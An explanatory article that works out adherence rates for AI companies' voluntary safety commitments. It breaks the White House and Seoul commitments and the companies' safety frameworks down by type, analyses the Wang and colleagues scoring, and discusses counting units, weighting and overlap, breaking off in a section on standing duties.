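# Counting kept and broken AI safety commitments by type

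## What is an adherence rate, and what did AI developers promise?

Since 2023 the companies that build the most capable AI systems, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have made public promises about safety. They have promised to test models before release, to guard them against theft and to report what the models can do. Nearly all of these promises are voluntary. An adherence rate measures how far a company, or a group of companies, has kept them. It is a fraction:

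adherence rate = commitments judged kept ÷ all commitments that were due and applied to the company

People usually leave out the denominator. Suppose that company A made 50 promises, all of them now due, and broke five, while company B made four and broke two. A kept 45 of its 50 promises, or 90%, and B kept two of its four, or 50%, but a list of breaches would make A look worse because it would have more entries. A company that promised nothing would have no breaches on the list, but it would also have no adherence rate, because the denominator would be zero.

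An overall rate can also mislead, which is the reason for counting by type. If A's five breaches are its only five promises on security, A has kept 90% of its promises overall but none of those on security.

Campaigners in other fields have figures of this kind. Almost 1,000 companies kept a pledge to stop using eggs from caged hens by a certain year. *Corporate campaigns work* puts that at 88% of the companies whose pledges had fallen due, which implies roughly 1,100 pledges in total. These pledges are easy to count because every company made much the same promise, with a date and a yes-or-no outcome. AI developers' promises are rarely as easy to count.

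### Lists without a denominator

*Artificial Guarantees*, which the campaign group ControlAI maintains and dates to January 2025, is a good example of a list. It compares what AI companies and their leaders say with what they do. One entry pairs Anthropic's reported assurance that it would not work to advance the state of the art in AI capabilities with the company's release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic advertised as raising "the industry bar for intelligence".

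That entry concerns something like a promise, but many of the others don't. Three of the Anthropic entries contrast a statement about the dangers of AI, or the need for oversight, with the company's lobbying on regulation. Several of the OpenAI entries record a change in how its chief executive, Sam Altman, talks about risk. These may be fair complaints about candour, but a change of tone doesn't break a commitment. ControlAI also doesn't count the promises that the companies kept, so nobody can work out from the list whether Anthropic broke one promise in three or one in a hundred.

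Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a website that follows what AI companies do about safety, has a different objection to this sort of "wall of shame". He thinks it discourages companies from making substantial, testable promises, because it penalises those that make real commitments and break some of them but not those that never make any, which he thinks tend to be worse. A grid could reduce this penalty by using separate colours for "never promised", "promised" and "does it", so that a promise looks better than silence. Stein-Perlman agreed that this would be an improvement but doubted it would help much, because he found almost all commitments too weak or vague to have much value. He worries less about open breaches than about companies that comply with weak policies and are unsafe anyway.

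An adherence rate partly addresses this by crediting company A with its 45 kept promises, which a list does not do. But companies still have an incentive to promise little, or only what is easy, and a high rate on trivial commitments is not evidence of safety. In *AI companies' commitments*, Stein-Perlman advises companies to announce good actions, demonstrate them where relevant, and keep plans distinct from binding commitments, which would make the counting more meaningful.

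### The White House commitments

The Biden administration gathered the White House commitments in three rounds. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed on 21 July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed that September. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the main academic scoring of the commitments, reports that Apple signed in July 2024, after launching Apple Intelligence. In total, 16 companies signed, and the commitments cover eight subjects.

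Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its faults. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Provenance data is attached to a file and records where the file came from.

| Commitment type | What the companies promised |
|---|---|
| Red-teaming | To test major new models with their own staff and independent experts, for biological, chemical, radiological and cyber risks, self-replication, dangers from tool use, and societal harms such as bias |
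| Information sharing | To set up or join a forum for common safety standards, and to work toward sharing information on dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards |
| Model weight security | To restrict access to unreleased weights to staff who need it, run a programme to detect insider threats, and keep the weights in a secure environment |
| Third-party reporting | To reward outsiders who report weaknesses, through bounties, contests or prizes |
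| Watermarking and provenance | To mark AI-made audio and visual content, and to offer tools that identify content from the company's own systems |
| Public reporting | To publish a report on each significant new model, with its capabilities, limitations, safety evaluations and societal risks |
| Societal risk research | To empower trust and safety teams, advance safety research and privacy, and protect children |
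| Society's greatest challenges | To support work on problems such as climate change and cancer, train students and workers, and help citizens understand AI |

These promises are of very different kinds. An outsider can usually find out whether a bug bounty exists, but it is much harder to imagine what would count as breaking a promise to "commit generally" to empowering a team.

The commitments are also narrower in their full text than in the July 2023 announcement. In the announcement, archived as AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies commit to testing "their AI systems" before release, with no exceptions. The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), limits any commitment that mentions particular models to those more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time. Its examples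 of that frontier are GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2.

The companies that joined in September 2023 signed a different clause. For them, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) covers models more powerful than the signing company's own most advanced model. Suppose a small developer's next model beats its last one but still trails GPT-4. The September wording would commit the developer to red-teaming that model, but the July wording would not. The September text is also looser in places. Companies need to attend to the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and the forum for sharing information must respect privacy law and existing contracts. Wang and colleagues score all 16 signatories on a single rubric, even though the companies did not all promise quite the same thing.

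The commitments have no deadlines or fixed end date. The companies said they were making them immediately and intended them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. President Trump repealed Biden's executive order on AI on the first day of his second term, but the companies' commitments were separate from the order and remained in place, as Wang and colleagues point out.

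No one was responsible for checking whether the companies kept their commitments. The administration said in its July 2023 announcement that it would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities", and it called the commitments a first step toward binding obligations. Within days, Claims Journal (2023) pointed out that some of the commitments called for outside oversight but gave no detail on who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. Wang and colleagues later called it a design flaw that the government had created no mechanism to monitor implementation or inform the public about it.

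Apple signed the voluntary commitments a year later. The White House fact sheet announcing this, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024), also reported that federal agencies had completed all of the 270-day tasks under Biden's executive order on schedule, and it described many of them individually. That is an adherence rate of 100%, with the tasks due as the denominator. The fact sheet gave no such account for the 15 companies that had already signed the commitments.

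### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024 the UK and South Korean governments announced a second set of promises at the AI Seoul Summit. The first 16 signatories were OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, xAI, IBM, Cohere, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, Naver, Zhipu.ai, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. On 7 February 2025 the UK government added more names to its page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI.

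Ten of the resulting 20 signatories had also signed the White House commitments, so the two sets together cover 26 companies, several of them outside the United States.

The Seoul text, reproduced in full in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs under three outcomes. The first outcome is that companies identify, assess and manage the risks of their frontier models, meaning those that match or exceed the most advanced models in existence. Each company promises to assess risk before deployment and, as appropriate, during training. It will set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how it will keep risk below them, and say what it will do if a model reaches one. If no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".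 It will also keep investing in its ability to do all of this.

The second outcome is accountability, under which the companies agree to adhere to the preceding paragraphs and to assign staff and resources to do so. Under the third, transparency, they agree to publish how they are implementing the commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. They also agree to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing their adherence, so a company could apparently satisfy this promise by explaining that outsiders take no part.

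One promise in the Seoul text is unusually easy to check because it is the only one in either set with a date. The signatories agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The four latecomers still complicate the count, because they appeared on the list only days before that summit opened and it is debatable whether a deadline that close applied to them.

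The Seoul signatories also affirmed a list of current best practices that repeats the eight White House subjects almost item for item. Companies such as xAI and Mistral AI, which never signed the White House commitments, therefore made versions of the same promises, and the ten companies that signed both sets of commitments made them twice.

### Safety frameworks

Safety frameworks are a third source of promises, and by far the most detailed. A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the concept in 2023, and companies began publishing frameworks that September, eight months before Seoul. By December 2025 there were twelve, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, since updated).

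Most of these promises follow an if-then pattern. For example, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk, which a model reaches if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" threshold, where a model could, for instance, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Such a promise can be kept or broken only once a model reaches the threshold.

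Each company writes its own framework, so the promises differ. METR found safeguards on deployment in all twelve frameworks, but conditions for halting development in only eight. The other four are from Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI, which had all accepted the extreme-case promise at Seoul. Scoring these companies on their frameworks alone would not test whether they had kept that promise.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve of these policies, concluded that vague commitments also make it difficult to determine whether companies have kept them. The Seoul text lets companies revise their frameworks if they publicly explain why. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development at specified danger thresholds,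 according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. Federal policy has instead favored voluntary commitments, such as the 308-word accord that technology executives signed at the White House in late September 2026. Under the accord, AI companies should follow safety protocols and set up internal teams to monitor their own progress. KSL's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* noted that the administration had yet to explain how this would work in practice.

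### Four decisions behind any rate

Turning these promises into a percentage requires four decisions. The first is whether to count "red-teaming" as one commitment or several. The second is how to count a promise that a company has since rewritten or withdrawn. The third is how much credit a company earns for keeping a promise partly or late. The fourth is how to judge the evidence, especially when a company has published nothing about whether it kept a promise.

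## What did the scoring of the White House commitments find for each type?

Wang and colleagues split the eight types of White House commitments into 30 indicators, using the commitments' own wording. They checked each indicator for all 16 signatories, which gives 16 × 30 = 480 company-indicator pairs. A company earned a point for an indicator if its public documents showed that it had done what the indicator describes. Together, the companies earned 256 of the 480 points, or 53.3%. Average scores by type ranged from 92% for watermarking and provenance to 23% for model weight security.

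### How the scoring worked

Wang and colleagues, for example, split the main sentence of the commitment on societal risk research into four indicators: trust and safety teams, safety research, privacy and protecting children. The other types have between two and seven. Each indicator is worth one point, so public reporting (seven indicators) counts for more than three times as much in a company's overall score as third-party reporting (two).

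The team collected each company's blog posts, technical reports, policies and model cards, which are short documents describing what a model can do and how people should use it. They then ran an automated search for evidence on each of the 480 pairs with Perplexity, an AI search service, and reviewed the pages it returned. They accepted only what a company had disclosed itself, not leaks or press reports. Two authors scored every pair separately. They agreed on 363 pairs, and the whole team settled the other 117 by discussion.

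The White House text doesn't specify how much a company must do to keep each commitment, so the team also had to write a criterion for each indicator. Some criteria are stricter than the promise. The companies promised that their red-teaming would give "significant attention" to a list of risks, but a company gets the point only if its red-teaming covers the whole list. Other criteria are easy to meet. A company could earn the point for "protect children" by partnering with Thorn, a non-profit that fights child sexual exploitation. Meta earned that point even though, as Wang and colleagues note, end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of such exploitation. The team gave credit for helpful steps but deducted nothing for conduct that undermined a commitment. A low average for a type can therefore mean that the companies did little or that the criteria were strict.

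For indicators that concern a particular model, the team scored each company's flagship: o1 for OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for Anthropic, Gemini 1.0 for Google, Llama 3.3 for Meta and Phi-4 for Microsoft. Palantir and Scale AI generally don't build their own models, so the team judged them on their main AI products. The choice of flagship can lower a company's score. Microsoft, for example, missed the point for safety evaluations because the Phi-4 technical report has no results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. But the team didn't apply the rule strictly. One of Microsoft's watermarking points is based on images that OpenAI's DALL-E generates through Microsoft's cloud, and two of Google's public reporting points cite documents about Gemma, a separate family of open models.

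The evidence stops at 31 December 2024, so the scores describe the companies' conduct in 2024, not today. Wang and colleagues presented the study at two conferences in 2025 without rescoring any company, and there appears to have been no rescoring since. The average differs slightly between versions of the paper (one abstract has 52%, another 54%), and only the 53.3% in the body of the later version matches the points.

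### The averages

The last three columns of this table count the companies that met all, some or none of a type's indicators.

| Commitment type | Indicators | Average score | Met all | Met some | Met none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | 4 | 92% | 14 | 1 | 1 |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | 1 | 15 | 0 |
| Societal risk research | 4 | 55% | 1 | 15 | 0 |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% | 2 | 14 | 0 |
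| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 0 | 11 | 5 |
| Third-party reporting | 2 | 34% | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Model weight security | 3 | 23% | 1 | 5 | 10 |

The abstract gives an average score of 17% for model weight security, which is the average without three points that Palantir received by default. The team gave default points when it judged that an indicator didn't apply to a company, so they aren't evidence that the company did anything. Palantir is the only company in the "met all" column for that type. Default credit matters more for watermarking, where it accounts for eight of the 14 full scores.

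Watermarking is the only type for which most companies met every indicator. For the other seven, the average score is a poor guide to how many companies did so. Public reporting has the second-highest average, but only Anthropic met all seven of its indicators. Third-party reporting has an average barely half as high, yet three companies (Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI) met both of its indicators. Red-teaming and society's greatest challenges have the same average, but two companies met every red-teaming indicator and none met every indicator on society's challenges.

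### What the averages hide

The next table breaks each type into its indicators and gives the number of companies, out of 16, that earned each point.

| Commitment type | Companies earning each point |
|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | Marking visual content 15; detection tools 15; work on standards 15; marking audio 14 |
| Public reporting | Capabilities 16; inappropriate uses 15; appropriate uses 12; limitations 12; societal risks 7; safety evaluations 5; results of adversarial testing 5 |
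| Societal risk research | Safety research 12; protecting children 11; privacy 10; empowering trust and safety teams 2 |
| Information sharing | Joining a forum 16; sharing with companies 9; a forum that shares information on risks 7; sharing with government 2 |
| Red-teaming | External testing 8; internal testing 7; coverage of all listed risks 2 |
| Society's greatest challenges | Research on major problems 9; education and training 8; helping citizens understand AI 0 |
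| Third-party reporting | AI systems in an existing bug bounty 7; new bounty, contest or prize 4 |
| Model weight security | Security around the weights 5; limits on access 4; insider threat detection 2 |

The average score for **information sharing** was 53%, with results ranging from 100% for joining a forum to 12.5% for sharing information with government. All 16 companies got the forum point because they belonged to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which a federal standards agency set up. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with government, because both had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to new models before and after release. Consortium membership wasn't enough for this point because Wang and colleagues found no evidence that companies pass non-public information to the government through it. Selling AI systems to federal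 agencies or testifying to Congress wasn't enough either.

Scores on the two indicators in between depend largely on which organizations a company belongs to. Six companies earned both points through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. IBM and Salesforce got the point for sharing with companies because they belong to the AI Alliance, another industry group. The ninth company to get that point is apparently Scale AI. According to the written justification for its score, it did not get the point, but the published averages add up only if it did. Inflection belongs to the Partnership on AI but got neither point, since the team saw no sign that private information was shared there.

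**Public reporting.** Every company described what its flagship can do, and all but Apple published a list of uses they prohibit or advise against. Far fewer published the information that would help an outsider judge whether a model is dangerous. Wang and colleagues observe that the market already gives companies a reason to report capabilities. It gives them much less reason to publish the results of attacks on their own models. Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta all described such testing without giving the results.

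The figure "five of 16 report safety evaluations" counts only companies that published tests for severe dangers, such as weapons of mass destruction and risks to child safety, and not just for toxic or biased output. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI met that criterion. Apple, Cohere, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia had also published safety evaluations, but theirs didn't meet it. If any published safety evaluation had been enough, ten companies would have the point and the indicator would be 63% instead of 31%. The stricter reading seems closer to the promise, which mentions dangerous capabilities, but the promise also lets companies withhold what it would be irresponsible to disclose.

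Some of the other scoring decisions here look uneven. Cohere got the point for limitations because its model card lists the languages the model supports, and Google got it for a short section at the end of a technical report. OpenAI didn't get it because its report on o1 discusses several safety challenges but doesn't cover the model's limitations comprehensively. I wouldn't draw conclusions from a difference of one or two points between companies.

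**Red-teaming.** Eight of the 16 companies earned the point for external red-teaming. Four of them (Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI) earned it only by taking part in the 2023 Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge. The flagships of Cohere, Nvidia and Stability AI date from 2024, so the event can't have tested them. IBM had hired an outside company to attack its flagship but got no point, because it published too little about how the exercise worked. Salesforce had run 19 internal exercises and two external ones but scored zero on red-teaming for much the same reason.

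Only Anthropic and OpenAI earned the point for covering every risk on the White House list. The other large developers came close. Google's report covered a broad range of risks but not the effects of tool use, and Microsoft's testing framework left out self-replication. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that Amazon or Meta had tested for either of these risks. The result would have been very different if companies had earned the point for covering most of the list.

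**Model weight security.** Leaving Palantir aside, only five companies scored any points here. Anthropic is the only one that disclosed an insider risk programme. OpenAI and Microsoft described both security controls around their models and limits on who can access them. Amazon described only the controls, and Google only the limits. Meta said it intended to introduce insider threat detection but didn't show that it had. IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce sell security services of this kind to their customers, but none clearly said it protects its own models the same way.

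**Third-party reporting.** The eight companies with no points are Apple, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple and Salesforce run bug bounties but had not said that these cover their AI systems. Scale AI had offered prize money for a hard exam for AI models, but that doesn't reward anyone for reporting a weakness. Wang and colleagues find the low scores surprising because a company has good reason to advertise a bounty. Silence is therefore stronger evidence of inaction here than it is for model weight security, where a company might reasonably keep its practices private.

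The five companies that scored one point out of two (50%) may deserve a higher score. The White House text lets a company either set up a new bounty or add AI systems to an existing one. Inflection set up a new bounty, and Adobe, Amazon, Google and Meta added AI systems to existing ones, so on a literal reading all five kept the promise.

**Societal risk research.** Most companies earned the points for safety research, privacy and protecting children, which are the vaguest promises in the set. OpenAI's point for safety research rests on its Preparedness Framework, which is a policy. Adobe had published research on fairness in AI but got no point because Wang and colleagues didn't consider it safety research. Fewer companies earned the point for "empower trust and safety teams", which required them to name such a team and show that it has the resources or authority to act. Google qualified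 because its team reviews products before launch, and Inflection because its team can block malicious users. This promise is as vague as the other three, so the low result is probably largely due to the criterion. Wang and colleagues also question whether commitments this broad are meaningful.

**Society's greatest challenges.** All 16 companies scored 0% on helping citizens understand AI, though Microsoft and OpenAI had done some work to explain it to the public. They had started a $2 million fund for AI education among voters and vulnerable communities, but the team judged that its purpose was to explain AI's capabilities rather than AI's nature, limitations and impact. Microsoft had also made a series with the comedian Trevor Noah, which didn't count because it was a one-off.

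Anthropic, the second-highest scorer overall, scored no points for this type. It offered courses, but they covered how to use its own model, Claude, and were not for students and workers in general. Palantir scored one point for a partnership with a green energy company, and Scale AI scored one for a partnership with a think tank on international security.

**Watermarking and provenance.** Of the eight companies that generate images or audio, six scored all four points. Stability AI missed the point for audio. Apple scored zero. It had said it intended to label AI-generated images in their metadata, but the team found no evidence that it had started.

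### Differences between companies

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%). Anthropic followed with 80.0%, Google with 76.7%, Microsoft with 73.3%, and Amazon and Meta with 66.7% each. IBM was well below them at 53.3%, followed by Nvidia and Salesforce (50.0% each), Palantir (46.7%), Cohere (43.3%) and Scale AI (40.0%). Adobe, Inflection and Stability AI scored 36.7% each, and Apple came last with 13.3%. The paper's running text gives lower figures for Palantir and Scale AI, but the figures here come from its chart and fit the published averages.

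The top six are exactly the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Members averaged 74.4% and the other ten companies 40.7%. The gap varies a great deal by type:

| Commitment type | Six Forum members | Ten other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party reporting | 75% | 10% |
| Red-teaming | 67% | 17% |
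| Information sharing | 83% | 35% |
| Model weight security | 44% | 10% |
| Societal risk research | 75% | 43% |
| Public reporting | 81% | 54% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 50% | 27% |
| Watermarking and provenance | 100% | 88% |

The 10% for model weight security comes entirely from points Palantir received by default. No company outside the Forum earned a point for this type by showing that it had taken action.

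Part of the gap comes from the scoring itself, because belonging to the Forum earns a company two points for information sharing. Without the two indicators that award those points, members would average 72.6% and the others 42.1%, so the gap would shrink only from about 34 percentage points to about 30.

Companies that signed earlier also scored higher. The seven that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the first group had slightly longer to act and to publish evidence, but both groups had at least 15 months. They therefore hypothesize instead that the commitments were a better match for the July signatories' businesses. This seems plausible, because promises about red-teaming and model weights make most sense for companies that train the most capable models.

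It is hard to say more than that, because the two groupings are almost the same. The July group is the Forum's six members plus Inflection. Inflection scored 36.7%, below the September average, so signing early doesn't seem to have done much on its own, though this is only one company. The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed companies' behaviour, because there is no earlier scoring to compare them with, and a company gets the same point for a practice it would have adopted anyway.

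Apple is even harder to compare with the other companies because it signed in July 2024, only about five months before the cutoff for evidence. It earned its four points for joining the consortium, reporting capabilities, safety research and privacy.

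## What counts as one commitment?

The White House commitments have eight numbered headings, and Wang and colleagues scored them as 30 indicators. Someone else could count the whole document as one commitment, or count each numbered commitment, each sentence, or each act that an outsider can check.

The choice of unit can completely change the adherence rate, even when the companies' conduct is the same. If each document counts as one commitment, each of the 16 companies made one, and none kept it because none earned all 30 points, so the rate is 0%. If each indicator counts as one commitment, the rate is 53.3%. Counting by document also hides differences between companies. OpenAI earned 25 points and Apple earned four, but each would be counted as having broken its only commitment.

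Small units avoid this. They also leave less to the scorer's judgement, although someone still has to decide where to divide the text. Wang and colleagues chose narrow yes-or-no indicators partly to limit that judgement, though they concede that such scores lose some information.

### Splitting a sentence

The seventh commitment, on societal risk research, has a heading and two sentences. In the first, the companies only recognise that avoiding bias and discrimination is important. In the second, they "commit generally" to five things. Wang and colleagues turned four of these into indicators (trust and safety teams, safety research, privacy and protecting children). They left out the fifth, working proactively to manage the risks of AI, which is so general that it could cover almost anything a company does about safety.

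The four indicators the heading was split into also leave out part of it. The heading is about research on societal risks, including bias and discrimination, but none of the indicators covers research on bias. Adobe's work on fairness in AI therefore earned no credit, even though it fits the heading well.

"Protect children" is now a single promise, but it is still hard to decide whether a company has kept it. Wang and colleagues point out that a company could stop its model from producing abuse imagery, or monitor how young children use it, and that these protect children in very different senses. Companies earned the same point for measures that were all sensible but quite different. Adobe got it for software that detects and blocks known abuse images, Anthropic for reporting such material to a national centre for missing and exploited children, and Amazon for working with Thorn on the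 design of its AI services. Readers cannot tell from the wording whether one of these measures is enough, or what a company would have to do to break the promise.

The team also split some commitments into many more indicators than others. It turned the public reporting commitment's list of what a report should contain into seven indicators, but the red-teaming commitment's list of five risk areas into only one. If each risk area had its own indicator, Google and Microsoft would probably have earned most of those points instead of none. Only Anthropic would have scored anything for public reporting if the team had treated the contents of a report as a single indicator.

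The split of the bounty promise at the word "or" is also open to question, because it turned two ways of keeping one promise into two indicators. Eight of the 16 companies did at least one of the two, so counting them as a single promise gives a rate of 50% instead of 34%.

The other case is the indicator for whether a company's forum shares information on risks. It is based on a sentence in the White House text that describes what such a forum "can facilitate" but doesn't commit the companies to anything. The heading above it does commit them to "work toward" sharing this kind of information, but two other indicators already cover that heading. Nine companies missed a point for something they had not clearly promised to do.

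### How political scientists count election pledges

Researchers who study election promises have dealt with this problem for decades. For *Testing the Mandate Model in Britain and the United States* (1996), Terry Royed listed specific pledges from the Reagan and Thatcher years and checked whether the winners carried them out. British Conservatives fulfilled more of theirs than either American party did.

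For a long time such studies were hard to compare. Most covered one country or a few, and according to *Party Mandates and Democracy* (Naurin, Royed and Thomson, 2019), researchers had not fully coordinated their definitions of a pledge or of fulfilment. In *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (2017), Thomson, Royed and colleagues agreed on common definitions and applied them to more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries.

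An earlier manuscript of that article, Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2016), covers 18,743 pledges and sets out the rule. A statement is a pledge if it commits a party to one specific action or outcome and researchers can clearly determine whether it occurred. Softer wording such as "we support" or "we favor" qualifies as well as "we will", as long as the party backs the action unequivocally. But "we will ensure that our government shows respect for families" doesn't qualify, because nobody could find evidence to settle whether it happened. The researchers class such statements as rhetoric and leave them out of the denominator.

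They then sort each pledge into one of three categories: fully fulfilled, partially fulfilled or not fulfilled.

They also tested how far they agreed with one another. Nine of them identified 99 pledges between them in part of the Canadian Conservatives' 2008 manifesto, but on average two researchers had both identified only 74% of the 99. Seven researchers judged whether 40 randomly chosen pledges had been fulfilled, and the average pair agreed on 93%. They apparently found it harder to agree on what a promise is than on whether a party kept it. However, the specialist on each country gave the other six the evidence, so the 93% doesn't show that they would all have found the same evidence on their own.

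The two scorers of the White House commitments agreed on 75.6% of company-indicator pairs. That is well below the pledge researchers' 93%, even though the scorers had only two categories and the pledge researchers had three. With two categories, people choosing at random would agree half the time. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the scorers' disagreement to ambiguous wording and to differences in how much detail companies publish. The two tests were not the same, but the gap suggests that many of the indicators remained hard to decide after the split.

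Parties keep more promises than people think. In 31 of the 33 countries in an international survey, more people disagreed than agreed that elected politicians try to keep their promises. Yet parties that went on to govern fulfilled 5,044 of their 8,547 pledges (59%) at least partially. The figure was 86% in Britain, where every government in the sample was a single-party majority, and over 60% for the parties of US presidents.

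The 59% for party pledges isn't directly comparable to the 53.3% for AI companies, because pledges were counted more leniently. The data for Italy and Spain don't separate full from partial fulfilment, so the main analyses combine the two for every country, whereas an AI company got no credit for meeting part of an indicator's criterion. The pledge figures also include promises that came true without any help from the party that made them. In Germany, 45% of opposition parties' pledges were at least partially fulfilled.

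### Three White House sentences under the pledge rule

The sentence on bounties passes because the companies commit to a specific action and an outsider can check whether a company rewards people who report weaknesses in its AI systems. Under the pledge rule, the sentence would most naturally count as one pledge that a company can keep in two ways.

The promise to protect children fails because it names no specific action or outcome to test. Thomson and colleagues also reject "we support fair treatment for all" for this reason. The word "generally" does not disqualify the promise, because the rule accepts soft language.

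The red-teaming sentence, which promises "significant attention" to a list of risks, is a doubtful case. An outsider with the right documents could find out whether a company had tested a model for the ability to copy itself, but not whether the attention was significant. Some coders would accept the sentence as a pledge and others would call it rhetoric. Wang and colleagues used coverage of the whole list as their criterion, which is testable but not quite what the companies promised.

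Applying the rule strictly would probably remove all four indicators on societal risk research, since "advance privacy" is no more specific than "protect children". The companies would then have earned 221 of 416 points, or 53.1%, which is almost exactly the original average. So the vaguest promises have little effect on the overall figure. The results by type would change more, because societal risk research would no longer have an adherence rate.

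### The unit sets the weights

Each indicator is worth one point, so public reporting accounts for 23% of a company's score and third-party reporting for 7%. These weights result from how many separate items each commitment contained and how finely the team divided them; the White House didn't rank the commitments this way.

The alternative is to score a company on each of the eight commitments and average the eight scores, which gives each commitment 12.5% of the total. Wang and colleagues include these averages in a chart, though they rank companies by indicators. The table compares the two methods for the seven highest-scoring companies.

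| Company | Every indicator equal | Every commitment equal |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 85% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 77% |
| Google | 77% | 72% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 74% |
| Amazon | 67% | 61% |
| Meta | 67% | 63% |
| IBM | 53% | 44% |
| Average of all 16 | 53% | 49% |

The average falls because the three commitments with the lowest scores have only two or three indicators each, so they gain weight when all eight commitments count equally. IBM loses nine percentage points because it earned six of its 16 points for public reporting.

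Google also drops behind Microsoft under equal weighting. Google has one point more overall and leads on public reporting, red-teaming and societal risk research. Microsoft leads on model weight security and third-party reporting, which have fewer indicators, so each indicator counts for more. Its lead on third-party reporting comes entirely from splitting the "or". Both companies had added AI systems to an existing bug bounty, and Microsoft had also set up a new one. If either is enough, Google gets full marks for that commitment and its average rises to 78%, ahead of Microsoft again.

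Neither set of weights reflects how much each promise matters for safety. Equal weighting makes helping with society's greatest challenges as important as protecting model weights from theft, which few people worried about severe risks would accept. Separate scores for each type avoid weighting the types against each other, but they still depend on how the scorers divided each commitment. Anyone who wants a single overall figure should at least check whether a ranking holds under both methods. OpenAI comes first under both, but Google and Microsoft are too close for their order to mean anything.

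### The same promise in several documents

Companies often make the same promise more than once. Even within the White House text, they commit to advancing AI safety research under both the first and the seventh commitment. Wang and colleagues count this promise once, under the seventh.

Commitments overlap far more across documents than within one. The November 2024 version of Anthropic's web page on its voluntary commitments lists eight documents, including the White House and Seoul commitments, a G7 code of conduct for AI developers, an accord on elections and a set of principles on child safety. Anthropic notes "considerable overlap" between them, and therefore organises the page by practice and names the documents that each practice serves. For example, its internal and external risk assessments serve the G7 code, the Seoul commitments and the Seoul AI Business Pledge. In the July 2026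 version, Anthropic adds the Trusted Tech Alliance to the list for these assessments.

Wang and colleagues recommend this kind of page to other companies but stress that it doesn't show that Anthropic met their standard or the White House's. The page's November 2024 version lists the 2023 White House commitments among its documents but doesn't link any individual practice to them.

An adherence rate can count one piece of conduct several times. On a transparency site run by the OECD, Anthropic answers a question about how it tests its models by referring the reader to the same section on risk assessments. A scorer who took each document separately would examine the same evidence repeatedly.

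Suppose a company has made ten different promises and kept five, a rate of 50%. If three of the kept promises each appear in four documents and the scorer counts every appearance, those three become 12, and the company has kept 14 of 19 promises, or 74%. If three of the broken promises are repeated instead, the same behavior produces a rate of five of 19, or 26%.

Election researchers face a comparable problem when several parties make similar pledges. Thomson and colleagues count such pledges once in their statistical models. They treat two pledges as similar if fulfilling one would at least partially fulfil the other, so a promise to cut a tax from 20% to 15% and a promise to cut it to 17.5% count as one.

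This works reasonably well for AI commitments, but the overlaps are often partial. The White House red-teaming promise includes bias and discrimination, whereas the core Seoul promises are about severe risks. A company that tested only for severe risks might fully keep its Seoul promise but only partly keep its White House one. It seems fairest to count the overlapping promise once and score it against the more demanding wording, because otherwise a company could earn full credit by satisfying the weaker version. Separate rates for each document are also fine, provided that nobody adds them together.

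### One-off promises and standing duties

A company joins a forum once, but it has to publish a report every time it releases an important new model. In the White House text, the reporting promise covers "all new significant model public releases within scope", and the red-teaming promise covers all major releases. A scorer can count each of these standing duties as one commitment or as a separate commitment for each release.

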